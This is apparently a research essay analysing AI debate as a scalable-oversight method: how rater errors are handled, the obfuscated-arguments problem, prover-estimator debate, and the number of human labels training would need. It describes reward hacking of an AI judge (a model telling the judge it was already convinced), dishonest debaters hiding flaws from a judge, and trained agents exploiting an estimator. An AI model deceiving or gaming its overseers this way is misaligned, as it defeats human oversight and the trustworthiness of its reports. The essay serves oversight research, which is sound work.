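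*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes this kind of exploitation with an AI judge in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model that answered without an opponent learned tricks such as telling the judge that the judge was already convinced. With a deliberately weakened judge, adding a critic and then a rebuttal brought accuracy close to what a critic alone achieved with the standard judge. The extra turn took no human time. But the weakened judge still got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training, at a similar rate to the standard judge.

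### Random errors and errors in the worst places

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the problem of consistently wrong judges open in 2024. They asked whether debate can verify computations when the oracle, which represents the human judge, is wrong on a random subset of questions. They also asked whether debate can verify some class of computations when the errors can fall on any subset of limited size. They noted that developers usually train a reward model to imitate human judgments from a limited sample, which adds more errors.

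Random errors are easier to handle. Suppose the plan takes the majority answer to three wordings of each question, and raters misjudge each wording independently 0.1% of the time. The majority is then wrong for about 3 questions in a million, so the chance of any wrong majority among 10,000 questions is about 3%. With five wordings, that chance falls to about 0.01%. As with extra votes on a contract clause, the extra answers take no human time.

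This works only if the mistakes depend on the wording. A reviewer who misunderstands a trial's design will probably misjudge it in all five versions. The plan also has to supply the wordings, because A would choose favourable ones. Even then, if A drafts the contract, it could search for a harmful clause that raters accept in two of three wordings, though it would need about 330,000 attempts instead of 1,000.

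If human judges' errors can fall anywhere, the judges may get the one question that matters wrong however it is worded. No protocol can then fix a plan that depends on that question.

### Letting B overrule some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting B choose a classifier that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as suspect, measured against some distribution μ. Whenever the debate calls for a human answer to a marked question, B may replace it with any answer.

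If A's false claim relies on human mistakes, an honest B marks those questions and substitutes the right answers. A dishonest B can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving says, without giving a formal proof, that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win if and only if it has an argument that still holds when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

If ε is 0.1% and μ is spread evenly over the 10,000 verdicts, B may overrule any ten of them. A vote in which 5,200 verdicts favour caffeine keeps its majority, even if raters also make ten mistakes. But if a contract needs every clause to be sound, B can win by overruling one clause, so the rule rejects good contracts as well as bad ones.

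A classifier covering every possible question would be far too large to write down, so Irving uses a frozen copy of B, which he calls Cliff. The judge queries Cliff on one question at a time and resets it after each answer. To check that Cliff stays within its limit, the judge samples questions from μ and counts how many Cliff rejects. These queries go to an AI system, so the rule adds no human judgments to a debate.

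But Cliff has to work out in advance how to treat any question that might come up. Irving suggests building Cliff up as the debate proceeds, but he doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can raise overlapping questions. He is also unsure what the rule achieves when the debaters' computing power is limited.

The choice of μ also matters, because it could describe either the questions people normally answer or the questions trained debaters end up asking. Raters who answer 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly may be wrong about most of the strange ones that debaters steer toward.

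Using ordinary questions also gives B too much power, as Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on Irving's post. In his analogy, the oracle determines whether computer programs halt. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to any one program, so B could overrule the oracle's answers about all of them. Questions about caffeine trials likewise make up far less than 0.1% of the questions people ordinarily answer, so B could overrule the verdicts on all 400 studies.

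### Plans that tolerate mistakes

The developer can instead design the plan so that a few wrong answers can't change its conclusion, a property Chen and colleagues call robustness. Debate then needs no extra human questions. The cross-examination protocol with fixed answers reaches the conclusion the plan gives with the raters' answers. That conclusion is right if the raters are wrong on no more than the share ε that the plan tolerates. The vote with 5,200 verdicts in favour still gives the right result if raters misjudge any 199 studies, and the judge asks at most one question.

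The remedy fails when mistakes cluster. If raters misread one type of trial that makes up 5% of the 10,000 studies, they misjudge 500 studies, which is enough to reverse the vote. The remedy also fails if A can choose the questions, because A can then fill the plan with ones that raters get wrong.

The Lipschitz condition gives similar protection against a slight bias on every question. If a shared bias moves every rater share by at most 8.6 points, the plan's chance of "yes" moves by less than 8.6 points at K = 1. At K = 4 the limit is 34 points, enough to turn a "yes" into a "no".

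Without an opponent, the judge needs more spot checks when raters share the same mistakes. Suppose the plan tolerates wrong answers on 2% of its questions, so A needs more than 2% false answers to reach a false conclusion. If raters misjudge 0.1% of the questions, A can answer those questions falsely and the raters will agree. The judge can then detect only the remaining 1.9%, so the number of checks rises from 2/0.02 = 100 to 2/0.019, or 106 after rounding up. If raters misjudge 1%, the number rises to 200, and it grows without limit as their error rate approaches 2%.

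Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prove that O(1/ε) questions are enough without cryptography, even if A has unlimited computing power. A works out its record of answers but doesn't send it. The judge saves A's state, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state before asking for another. A therefore can't adapt any answer to the other questions, provided it has no outside storage that the judge fails to rewind.

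The judge picks the entries at random, so misjudged questions come up only in proportion to their share of the total. The proof still treats the oracle's answers as correct.

In a test with an image classifier as the oracle, the judge made a median of about 76 queries for computations with between 256 and 67 million oracle calls. The researchers set the chance of accepting a false claim at 2^−40. With 76 random checks, the chance is that low only if a false record is wrong in about 30% of its entries, so the test computations must have been very tolerant of errors. A plan that tolerates only 1% errors would need about 2,800 checks for the same certainty.

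The proof by Li and colleagues, whose protocol lets B reject oversensitive arguments, also assumes that the final human answer is correct. If A's claim is false, each run of their protocol has at least a ρ^−h chance of catching it. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. If raters also misjudge 0.1% of the final questions, A might be able to put all its lies in those questions and never lose. The protocol is therefore safe only if the raters' error rate is well below ρ^−h.

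| Proposal | Human questions | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Several wordings, majority answer | No extra | Simple calculation, if mistakes on different wordings are independent |
| B overrules a share ε | No extra per debate | None; Irving states the result for unlimited debaters |
| Robust plan with debate | At most one | Follows from the 2024 theorem, if raters err on at most a share ε |
| Robust plan with spot checks | 2/ε, or more if raters share mistakes | Chen and colleagues prove 2/ε for correct oracles |
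| Rewinding | O(1/ε) | Guan and colleagues, for correct oracles |
| Limit on sensitivity | One per run, about ρ^h runs | Li and colleagues, for correct final answers |

### Measuring how often raters are wrong

All of these remedies depend on knowing roughly how often raters are wrong, and on which questions. Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε when many questions have no known right answer. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare against. To show with 95% confidence that raters misjudge fewer than 0.1% of questions, the developer would need about 3,000 such comparisons without a mistake.

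Training changes which questions reach the raters, so the developer would have to draw the 3,000 from recent debates and repeat the exercise as the debaters improve. Irving also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little. That value reflects how much error the task can tolerate, which may be less than the raters make.

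## How many debates are needed when the argument is not written out in full?

Recursive debate is for arguments that are too long for A to write out. A writes only a few subclaims that together imply its answer. B disputes one of them, A splits it into smaller subclaims, and so on, until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. The dispute over a code change that came down to a library version followed this pattern. With w = 10 subclaims per round and h = 4 rounds, the full argument has 10,000 final claims, but the debaters write only 40 subclaims and a person judges one.

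This saves human time only if B can tell which subclaim is false.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who found the problems hard. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error without either debater knowing where the error was. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

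Prime numbers provide the standard example. Suppose x is a 2,048-bit product of two large secret primes. Fast tests can show that x is not prime without revealing its factors. A still claims that x is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but no known method can feasibly find which range contains the factor for numbers of this size. B therefore has to guess, although A has done almost no work.

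Each round divides the disputed range by ten, so it takes more than 300 rounds to reach a single number. Anyone with a computer could then settle the dispute with one division. B reaches the factor only if it guesses correctly in every round, which happens about once in 10^308 debates.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried about a general method that works for ordinary questions. To defend a false claim F, A picks a statement P that has about a 50% chance of being true. It then asserts P and asserts that P implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. It is the first if P is false and the second if P is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A doesn't know whether P is true, it doesn't know which assertion is false. Each assertion can be split again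 in a similar way, and after 20 rounds one of about a million statements is false.

A dishonest B can say that a long, entirely correct argument must have a flaw somewhere, so the judge can't solve the problem by siding with B whenever B says this. In one honest physics argument from the experiments, the debaters disagreed most over a final claim that one considered about 100% likely and the other 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

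### The cost of picking at random

If B can't locate the flaw, it can still pick subclaims at random. When the argument has a single flaw, B picks the right subclaim with probability 1/w in each round, so over h rounds it reaches the flaw once in w^h debates on average. Each debate uses one human answer. With w = 10 and h = 4, B needs an average of 10,000 debates, and therefore 10,000 human answers, to reach the flaw once. Doubling the number of rounds raises this to 100 million.

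Because w^h is also the number of final claims in the full argument, people do at least as much work as they would by checking every final claim directly. They may do more, because random picks repeat claims, and a 95% chance of finding the flaw takes about 30,000 debates. Meanwhile, training hardly penalises the lie, because A wins 9,999 of every 10,000 debates in which it lies.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a developer can trust only arguments in which random picking would find a flaw if the conclusion were false. These arguments are either small or robust enough that a false conclusion requires many flaws. They added that a developer who can check enough steps to find a flaw this way may not need a complicated debate. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judges could look for errors.

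### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different remedy in June 2025 and published a corrected version in July 2026. B, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw, and A, the prover, has to show where B's probabilities are wrong.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in every round, where ρ describes how sensitive A's argument is to small errors. The corrected protocol runs as follows:

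1. A answers the question yes or no, and B states p, its probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw comes out "yes" with probability p, and A earns 1/ρ^(h+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. A declares that p is too high, too low or about right.
3. A splits the current claim into w subclaims. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, determines whether the claim is true from the truth of its subclaims.
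4. B gives a probability for each subclaim and states how the subclaims depend on one another.
5. A random draw from B's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the marks into a result of 1 or 0 for the current claim. If A said "too low", it earns the round's stake times (result − p). If A said "too high", it earns the stake times (p − result). If A said "about right", it earns nothing.
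6. A picks one subclaim to continue with. B's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debaters return to step 2.
7. After h rounds, A again declares whether p is too high or too low, and a person judges the remaining claim. A is paid as in step 5, with the person's answer as the result and a stake of 1.

B's payoff is the negative of A's. With ρ = 2 and h = 4, the initial payment is at most 1/32, and the stakes are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in the four rounds and 1 for the human judgment.

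Step 5 checks B for consistency. If B gives a claim a probability of 10% and then gives all its supporting subclaims 99%, the result will usually be 1, and A gains from having said "too low". The human judgment in step 7 stops B from giving probabilities that are consistent with each other but wrong at every level.

### Why neither side gains by lying

Suppose A correctly answers "yes." Every claim rests on ten pieces of evidence and holds if more than half are sound. Here, all ten are sound. If B is honest and certain, it gives 100% throughout, and A earns 1/32, or about 0.031.

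Now suppose B gives A's answer only 10%. To stay consistent, B must say how the evidence fails 90% of the time. B loses least by stating that the first five pieces fail together 45% of the time, the other five fail together another 45%, and no piece fails otherwise. Each piece then has a probability of 55%, so B's error on any one piece is half its error on the claim. B can repeat this in every round, reducing its error to 22.5%, then 11.25%, then 5.6%. The consistency checks earn A nothing on average, but the person then confirms the last subclaim, and A collects 0.056 at full stake. With its small average share of the initial payment, A earns about 0.059, so lying leaves B about 0.028 worse off.

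B's error can shrink by a factor of ρ per round, but the stake grows by the same factor to offset this, so at the end B always stands to lose ρ times what it gained from its opening lie.

Lying doesn't help A either. In the prime number example, A's claim is true only if all ten ranges are free of factors. B knows from a fast test that x is not prime, so it sets p to 0 and A gets no initial payment. B then gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors and adds that exactly one of them contains a factor, which is consistent with p = 0. A picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Like B, A doesn't know where the factor is, so it gains a tenth of the stake nine times out of ten and loses nine-tenths of it the other time, which averages to zero. In the next round B gives each smaller range 99%, and A's average is zero again.

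### How sensitive the argument may be

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about subclaims cause errors at most ρ times as large about the claim those subclaims support. If B's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability that the rule gives for the claim must be within ρε of the truth.

If B may be wrong about each of ten sound pieces of evidence 1% of the time, and the claim is decided by majority, B can split the pieces into two groups of five and let each group fail together 1% of the time. The claim then fails 2% of the time, so ρ is 2. If only seven of the ten pieces are sound, two failures overturn the claim, and ρ rises to 3.5. If the claim needs all ten, B can let each piece fail separately 1% of the time, so the claim fails 10% of the time and ρ is 10.

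The July 2026 correction changed this condition. The June 2025 preprint required errors to shrink from round to round, so that errors of ε about the subclaims would move the claim by less than ε/2. It compared B's probability for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. Independent mistakes do shrink this way. If each of the ten pieces fails independently 1% of the time, five of them fail together in only about one case in 40 million. But B chooses how the subclaims depend on one another, so it can make the failures coincide, as in the two groups of five.

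No decomposition can make errors shrink when they coincide. B can always assign probability ε to some set of failures that overturns the claim, so the claim is wrong with probability ε while no subclaim is off by more than ε. The corrected version therefore lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ per round, measures them by B's overall probability for each subclaim, and raises the stakes to match. Under the new condition, ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity of the rule, a quantity from the study of how many entries an algorithm must read to check an untrusted proof.

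Only an honest A needs a stable argument. An honest B can still keep A's payoff low when A's argument is unstable or its subclaims are too hard for either debater, so an unstable argument makes the developer miss a correct answer but not accept a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 assumes that A can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument, which the paper calls provability, and that the argument is ρ-stable. An honest A then has an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(h+1) on each question that meets these conditions, whatever B does and however much computing power B has.

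For soundness, the theorem fixes any strategy for A, honest or not. A suitable B then exists that holds A's average payoff to at most

P[A answers correctly] / ρ^(h+1) + η,

where η is an error that B can reduce by working harder. An A that always lies gets almost nothing, and an A that lies on 5% of questions forgoes 5% of the honest payoff.

The proof builds B by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them repeatedly. Whenever A could tell B's probabilities from the true answers on average, the proof adjusts them, and an online gradient descent argument limits how many adjustments are necessary. At the end, A can't do noticeably better than chance at spotting where B errs. Nobody could run this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable B of limited size exists, but training has to find one.

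That B has a size of order w·2^(3w)·n·h²/η², counted in steps that may call A, where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3w) is there because B has to represent every combination of true and false subclaims. With w = 10, h = 4, ρ = 2 and η small enough for lies to be detected on 5% of questions, the expression comes to about 7 × 10^16 times the length of the question. Predicting the answers to all 10,000 final claims would take far less computation. By this bound, B takes less computation than predicting every final claim only when debates are more than 40 rounds deep. Real models might need much less than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

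Theorem 6.2 uses these payoffs to make a prediction about training. It applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A commits to a strategy and B then plays its best reply. If A is honest whenever it can be and the other conditions hold, A can earn close to 1/ρ^(h+1). A strategy that is often wrong earns noticeably less, so it can't be A's best choice. In equilibrium, A is therefore wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions, where ε is now a small tolerance that the developer chooses.

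Stability and provability must hold on all but about a fraction ε/ρ^(h+1) of questions, or all but one in 640 for ε = 5%, ρ = 2 and h = 4. On a question where A's argument is unstable, A could lose a payoff of about 1, which would cancel its gains from ρ^(h+1) honest debates. If A recognises such questions, it could avoid this loss by always declaring B's probabilities about right, which never loses it any payoff.

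### From the payoff gap to a number of debates

The payoff gap, which is the difference between an honest A's payoff and a lying A's payoff, is about 1/ρ^(h+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal appears after about ρ^h debates, compared with w^h when B picks subclaims at random. Each debate takes one human judgment, so the number of human judgments is the same as the number of debates.

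For w = 10, h = 4 and ρ = 2, that is 16 debates instead of 10,000. But if each round splits a computation in half, as in the halving protocol, both halves have to be correct, so ρ = 2. A computation of T steps takes h = log T rounds, so ρ^h equals T. Prover-estimator debate therefore needs about a million debates for a million-step computation, the same as random picking. If A can write the computation out, a single human answer settles it.

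| Argument | w | h | ρ | Random picking, w^h | Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate, ρ^h | If payoffs vary by about 1, ρ^(2h+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten, all sound | 10 | 4 | 2 | 10,000 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Majority of ten, seven sound | 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 10,000 | 150 | 276,000 |
| All ten needed | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| Million steps, halved | 2 | 20 | 2 | 1 million | 1 million | 4.4 trillion |

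Comparing 16 with 10,000 overstates the protocol's advantage, because the 10,000 assumes an argument with a single flaw. A majority argument can't fail because of one flaw. If the claim is false, at least five of its ten pieces of evidence are false, and so are at least five of the ten pieces supporting each of those. At least one final claim in 16 is therefore false, and a B that picked at random would reach one on average at least once in every 16 debates. For stable arguments, random picking is already as good as the estimate. The estimator adds protection when A offers an argument that isn't stable.

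Li and colleagues' protocol gives the same protection more simply, by ruling out oversensitive arguments. In one example, A claims that two-thirds of the published papers support a conclusion that needs the support of only a majority. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers A cites don't support it, so B checks one of those at random. When a rule gives subclaims unequal weight, B uses a linear program to work out how often to pick each one.

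The number of debates needed depends on ρ^h in both protocols, but evidence accumulates faster in the protocol of Li and colleagues. An honest A never loses there, so one loss shows that A lied. With ρ = 2 and h = 4, 72 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability. Their guarantee holds for every question, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound A's payoff only on average over questions. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so training doesn't depend on B adapting to A.

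### Measuring a small gap in noisy payoffs

In prover-estimator debate, an honest A can lose a round by chance, so one bad payoff doesn't show that A was dishonest, and the developer has to compare average payoffs. The following calculation is not in the paper. Measuring an average to within g takes about (σ/g)² debates, where σ is the typical spread of the payoffs. If g is the gap, 1/ρ^(h+1), and the payoffs vary by about 1, this comes to about ρ^(2h+2) debates. For ρ = 2 and h = 4, that is 1,024 instead of 16.

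With 1,024 debates, the measurement error is still as large as the gap. To tell an honest A from a lying one about 98% of the time, the developer would need around 16 times as many, or roughly 16,000 debates. That is more than the 10,000 final claims in the entire argument.

Whether payoffs vary that much depends on how sure B is. If B gives the last claim a 50% probability, A wins or loses 0.5 on the human judgment, and the developer needs about 256 debates to bring the error down to the size of the gap. In the prime number example, B is almost certain by the last round. A's payoff has a spread of only about 0.05 over four rounds, so three debates would give the same precision. The estimate of ρ^h is about right when large payoffs occur in only roughly one debate in ρ^(h+1), but it is far too low when B is often unsure about the question that reaches the person.

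The developer can remove part of the noise without more human judgments. In step 5, a program can reward A with the average result that B's probabilities imply, rather than drawing one result at random. The human judgment is still noisy, and it has the largest stake.

A training run can spread these debates across different questions, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantee on average over a distribution of questions.

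### One rater instead of a large sample

A's final payoff is proportional to the difference between the human answer and p, so if raters disagree, one randomly chosen rater gives the right payoff on average. The paper doesn't discuss this advantage of the payment rule because it treats human answers as fixed.

Suppose 75% of raters would accept the last claim, B puts the share at 60%, and A says "too low". A gains 0.4 if the rater accepts the claim and loses 0.6 if the rater rejects it. A's average gain is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which equals B's error. When the judge instead tests whether a stated share lies within a fixed tolerance, as in the protocol for noisy judges, it needs m answers to reach an all-or-nothing verdict.

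Barnes and Christiano had found a weakness in all-or-nothing verdicts in their own debates. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater gives it 99.99%, the dishonest figure looks better 98% of the time, so a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities and trained the debaters to maximise their average score.

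Scoring each debate by a single rater's answer reduces the number of raters per dispute, but more debates are then needed to average out the noise. How many still depends on the payoff gap. The theorems also haven't been proved for cases where raters disagree. The completeness proof assumes that every subclaim has one correct answer, but with divided raters A would need to predict the share of raters giving each answer.

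### Which honest arguments are stable?

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that summarises the paper. She praised the formal work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading, since it implies that the protocol avoids obfuscation. Irving replied that he agreed with her comment.

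The original problem was to tell obfuscated arguments apart from long, correct arguments in which every step matters. She objects that the new protocol doesn't do this for the examples that first raised the problem. A judge could always guard against obfuscation by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this would also reject those correct arguments.

Barnes was commenting on the preprint, whose condition ruled out any argument in which errors can build up, such as a mathematical proof that needs every step. The corrected condition allows such a proof, but ρ is then as large as w, so the developer needs as many debates as with random picking. The same is true for a contract with one fatal clause or a program that a single bug can break. Her objection is now about the number of debates needed.

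Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The preprint proposed constructing such arguments by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But no number of questions to the oracle can establish that the evidence is independent, so somebody has to know this from another source. If ten studies all rely on the same faulty exam data, a majority of them can support a false conclusion without any debater lying. In that case, a developer who wrongly assumed the studies were independent would put safety at risk as well as usefulness.

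The requirement that A can answer every subclaim also excludes some cases. A translator may be sure from long experience that a translation is right, but unable to answer each of the smaller questions that would justify it to a layperson. Barnes gives the related example of a model that has learned to translate a language without any parallel texts.

Another commenter asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes A and B have similar abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that B must be able to know what A knows. He expects a stronger A to have arguments that B can't defend against.

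### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator. The two copies debated multiple-choice questions about long texts, with larger language models replacing the human judge. Training did not produce truthful play. The agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or into exchanges that conveyed no information.

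Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theory and what gradient-based training can reach, and argue that small scale is not the only cause. Their experiment can't separate these explanations well because it used one small base model and updated the prover at most 20 times, once after every five estimator updates. They also ran only three debates per question in each iteration, which is few when the expected payoff gap is small and the payoffs are noisy.

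Their training also used far more judgments than the protocol allows. They scored the estimator on each subclaim against the correct answer, instead of having the oracle judge only the last one. If people had supplied those answers, a debate with w = 10 and h = 4 would have required 40 human judgments rather than one.

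## How many human labels would a training run need?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the number of human judgments in one debate, but a training run consists of many debates. They infer that training can scale to arbitrarily complex computations "while still only requiring a bounded number of human judgements" because they equate what training requires with the judge's queries.

When the number of human answers per debate is fixed, longer tasks don't require more human labels per debate. But models may need more practice to learn longer tasks, and the theorems don't rule that out.

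The intended training method is self-play, which the program AlphaZero used to learn Go by playing against itself. A program can determine who won a finished game of Go, so extra games required only more computing time. In a debate, a person may have to decide the winner. The theorems show that the side with the right answer can earn the higher average payoff, but they don't give an upper limit on how many debates a model must play before it learns to do so.

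### A budget with four factors

A training run needs N × f × m × R human answers, where N is the number of training debates, f is the share of them that reach a person, m is the number of answers per dispute, and R is the number of times the developer repeats each debate.

| Factor | What determines it | Limit from the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| N, training debates | How quickly the models learn | None for language models trained by gradient updates |
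| f, share that reach a person | How often B disputes a human verdict | At most 1, and always 1 in prover-estimator debate |
| m, answers per dispute | The protocol and K | 1 with fixed answers, 19.9 million with noisy ones at K = 1, 1 in prover-estimator debate |
| R, repeats | How reliable each verdict has to be | 1 with fixed answers, about 130 for 99% reliability with noisy ones |

During training, the developer can usually run each debate once (R = 1). With noisy judges the honest side may win only 60% of debates, but training averages over many debates, so the reward still favors the honest side on average. Repeating one debate 130 times would use judges' answers that could have covered 130 different questions.

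The noise raises N instead. With fixed answers, one debate against a capable opponent is enough to expose a lie. But if honest debaters win 60% of the time and liars 40%, it takes about 100 debates to tell them apart with 98% reliability.

The share f is hard to predict because it depends on how the debaters behave while they are still learning.

### 100,000 debates under three protocols

Suppose the developer runs 100,000 debates once each. Published debate training offers little to check this assumption against. Guan and Hou's small experiment made at most 120 updates, counting both debaters. Over 120 updates, 100,000 debates would be about 830 per update, or about 280 questions at their rate of three debates per question. That is a plausible size for a small run, but it doesn't show how many debates a successful run would need.

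The table uses K = 1 for the noisy protocol. "Leanest" means the version with the smallest constants, which needs 2,070 answers per dispute.

| Protocol | Debates that reach people | Answers per dispute | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, B always names a human verdict | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Noisy, published, every debate disputed | 100,000 | 19.9 million | 2 trillion |
| Noisy, published, 4% disputed | 4,000 | 19.9 million | 80 billion |
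| Noisy, published, honest debaters with the same accurate predictions | Almost certainly none | 19.9 million | Almost certainly 0 |
| Noisy, leanest, every debate disputed | 100,000 | 2,070 | 207 million |
| Noisy, leanest, 4% disputed | 4,000 | 2,070 | 8.3 million |
| Prover-estimator | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

The theory best describes a run that needs no human answers, but no developer could start there, because both debaters would already have to be honest and predict raters almost perfectly. Little would then be left to train. In such a run, the human judge serves only as a deterrent. If B stopped challenging entries because challenges were never rewarded, A could begin to misstate the raters' views without being penalized.

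A real run would start with many disputes and, if training worked, end with few. Suppose all of the first 10,000 debates end in a dispute, and 4% of the other 90,000 do. People then have to settle 13,600 disputes, which takes about 271 billion answers with the published constants and 28 million with the leanest ones.

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol for fixed answers need at most 100,000 answers each. At one minute per answer, that is about 1,670 hours, or ten months of work for one person. If each question took ten seconds, like spotting a misplaced comma, the total would be 280 hours. If each took an eight-hour day, like reviewing a long trial report, it would be 800,000 hours, or 400 years. To estimate the labeling time, the developer therefore needs to know how long the final questions take as well as how many there are.

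With fixed answers, each of the 100,000 human labels settles a debate, whereas in prover-estimator debate each label only adds a noisy payoff to an average. With ρ = 2 and h = 4, telling an honest A from a lying one takes around 16,000 debates if payoffs vary by about 1, so 100,000 debates would allow only six such comparisons. With ρ = 3.5, 100,000 debates would not be enough for one comparison.

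### How many debates the models need

The closest thing to a theoretical estimate of N is in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which is by a different group from *How to Avoid Debate*. The paper treats debate as a game that two players repeat many times, each choosing one message from a huge list. It measures learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always sending the single message that was best in hindsight. Debate is a zero-sum game, so if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

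They use Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. Before each play, the algorithm adds random noise to the messages' scores and looks for the message that would have done best against everything the opponent has sent so far. Its total regret over N plays is O(√(N ln V)), where V is the number of possible messages. Ignoring constants, the average regret is therefore about √(ln V/N), so reaching an average regret of g takes about (ln V)/g² plays.

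The number of plays depends on V only through its logarithm, so it grows in proportion to message length. A message of 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible values, so ln V is about 693. An average regret of 0.1 then takes about 69,000 plays, close to the 100,000 debates assumed above. An average regret of 0.01 takes 6.9 million.

The payoff gap in prover-estimator debate with ρ = 2 and h = 4 is 1/32. Bringing average regret down to that level would take about 710,000 plays. The theorem assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and rescaling it for payoffs between −1 and 1 raises the number to about 2.8 million.

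Without the noise, even a player that could always find the exact best reply to past play would need far more plays. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, any efficient algorithm of that kind has regret of order √V, which is 2^500 for 1,000-bit messages.

These are numbers of plays, and the number of human answers could be much larger. The theorem counts each search for the best message as one step, but to find that message, a player has to know how the judge would have ruled on messages nobody sent. If people supplied those rulings, one search could need more answers than all the debates played so far needed. If a model of the judge supplied them, the human labels would be used to train that model. Ordinary training avoids the search by updating the debater from the payoffs of messages it sent, but then the bound doesn't apply.

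The paper's experiments don't fill this gap because they involve no training. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge in debates of up to five rounds on 100 reading-comprehension questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the researchers added noise to the scores the debaters saw and made the debaters' wording more random than when they did neither (one-tailed p = 0.045). But they tested three variants against the baseline, so this result could easily be chance.

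Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask whether training would reach the equilibrium. Their safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. As weak evidence that training would reach the equilibrium, they point out that algorithms can solve games of the prover-estimator type in polynomial time when the whole game fits in a table, which debates between language models do not. They add that the time needed may have large constants or exponents, because a model may have to turn knowledge it gained from many examples into very large step-by-step arguments.

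Updating B more often than A also increases the number of debates needed. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates of B for each update of A, so that A always learns from debates against an opponent close to its best reply. Suppose the developer uses 1,000 debates per update, roughly enough to reduce the measurement error to the size of the payoff gap when payoffs vary by about 1. Then 100,000 debates allow 100 updates, and with five updates of B for each update of A, only about 17 of those train A.

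### Labels the debaters need beforehand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can learn to predict human answers from pre-training and self-play, without human labels. If they can't, the developer will need labels to teach them what they're missing.

In the noisy protocol, an honest debater has to know the raters' share at every step to within 1/(8D), which is 0.08 percentage points at K = 1. If its model of the raters is wrong, drawing more samples from that model doesn't help.

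A debater that knew nothing about the raters would have to draw its 192 D² ln(100T) samples per step from real people. That is about 80 million answers per question for a transcript of a million steps. The 400 studies in the caffeine review would require 32 billion answers, although the researcher could carry out the plan by hand with 400 answers.

A model that generalised from one study to the next would need far fewer human labels. But the paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that any model predicts raters this well.

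Checking the model's precision also takes many labels. A developer could ask one rater about each of a million studies and compare the answers with the model's predictions. If about three-quarters of the answers are "flawed", this would measure the model's average error to within about 0.08 points. But even if the average error were zero, the model could be ten points too high on half the studies and ten points too low on the rest. The theorem requires accuracy on every question, because a dishonest B can choose the one where the model is least accurate.

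With fixed answers, an honest A needs to be about 99.99% accurate to reliably complete a 400-study review without a mistake. To show with 95% confidence that A makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000, a developer would need to compare about 30,000 of A's answers with human answers and find no mistakes. That is almost a third of the labels in the 100,000-debate run.

Self-play can correct a prediction only when a dispute brings in a human answer. Suppose A and B are copies of one model, and both predict that 70% of raters would call study 217 flawed when the true share is 75%. B does not challenge A's prediction, so the debate ends without any rater seeing the study, and both copies make the same mistake in the next debate.

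The developer could have B challenge a random verdict in, for example, 1% of the 100,000 debates. People would then settle 1,000 extra disputes, which would take 20 billion answers with the published constants or 2 million with the leanest ones. But the challenges would test only one in 40,000 of the 40 million verdicts across all 100,000 debates.

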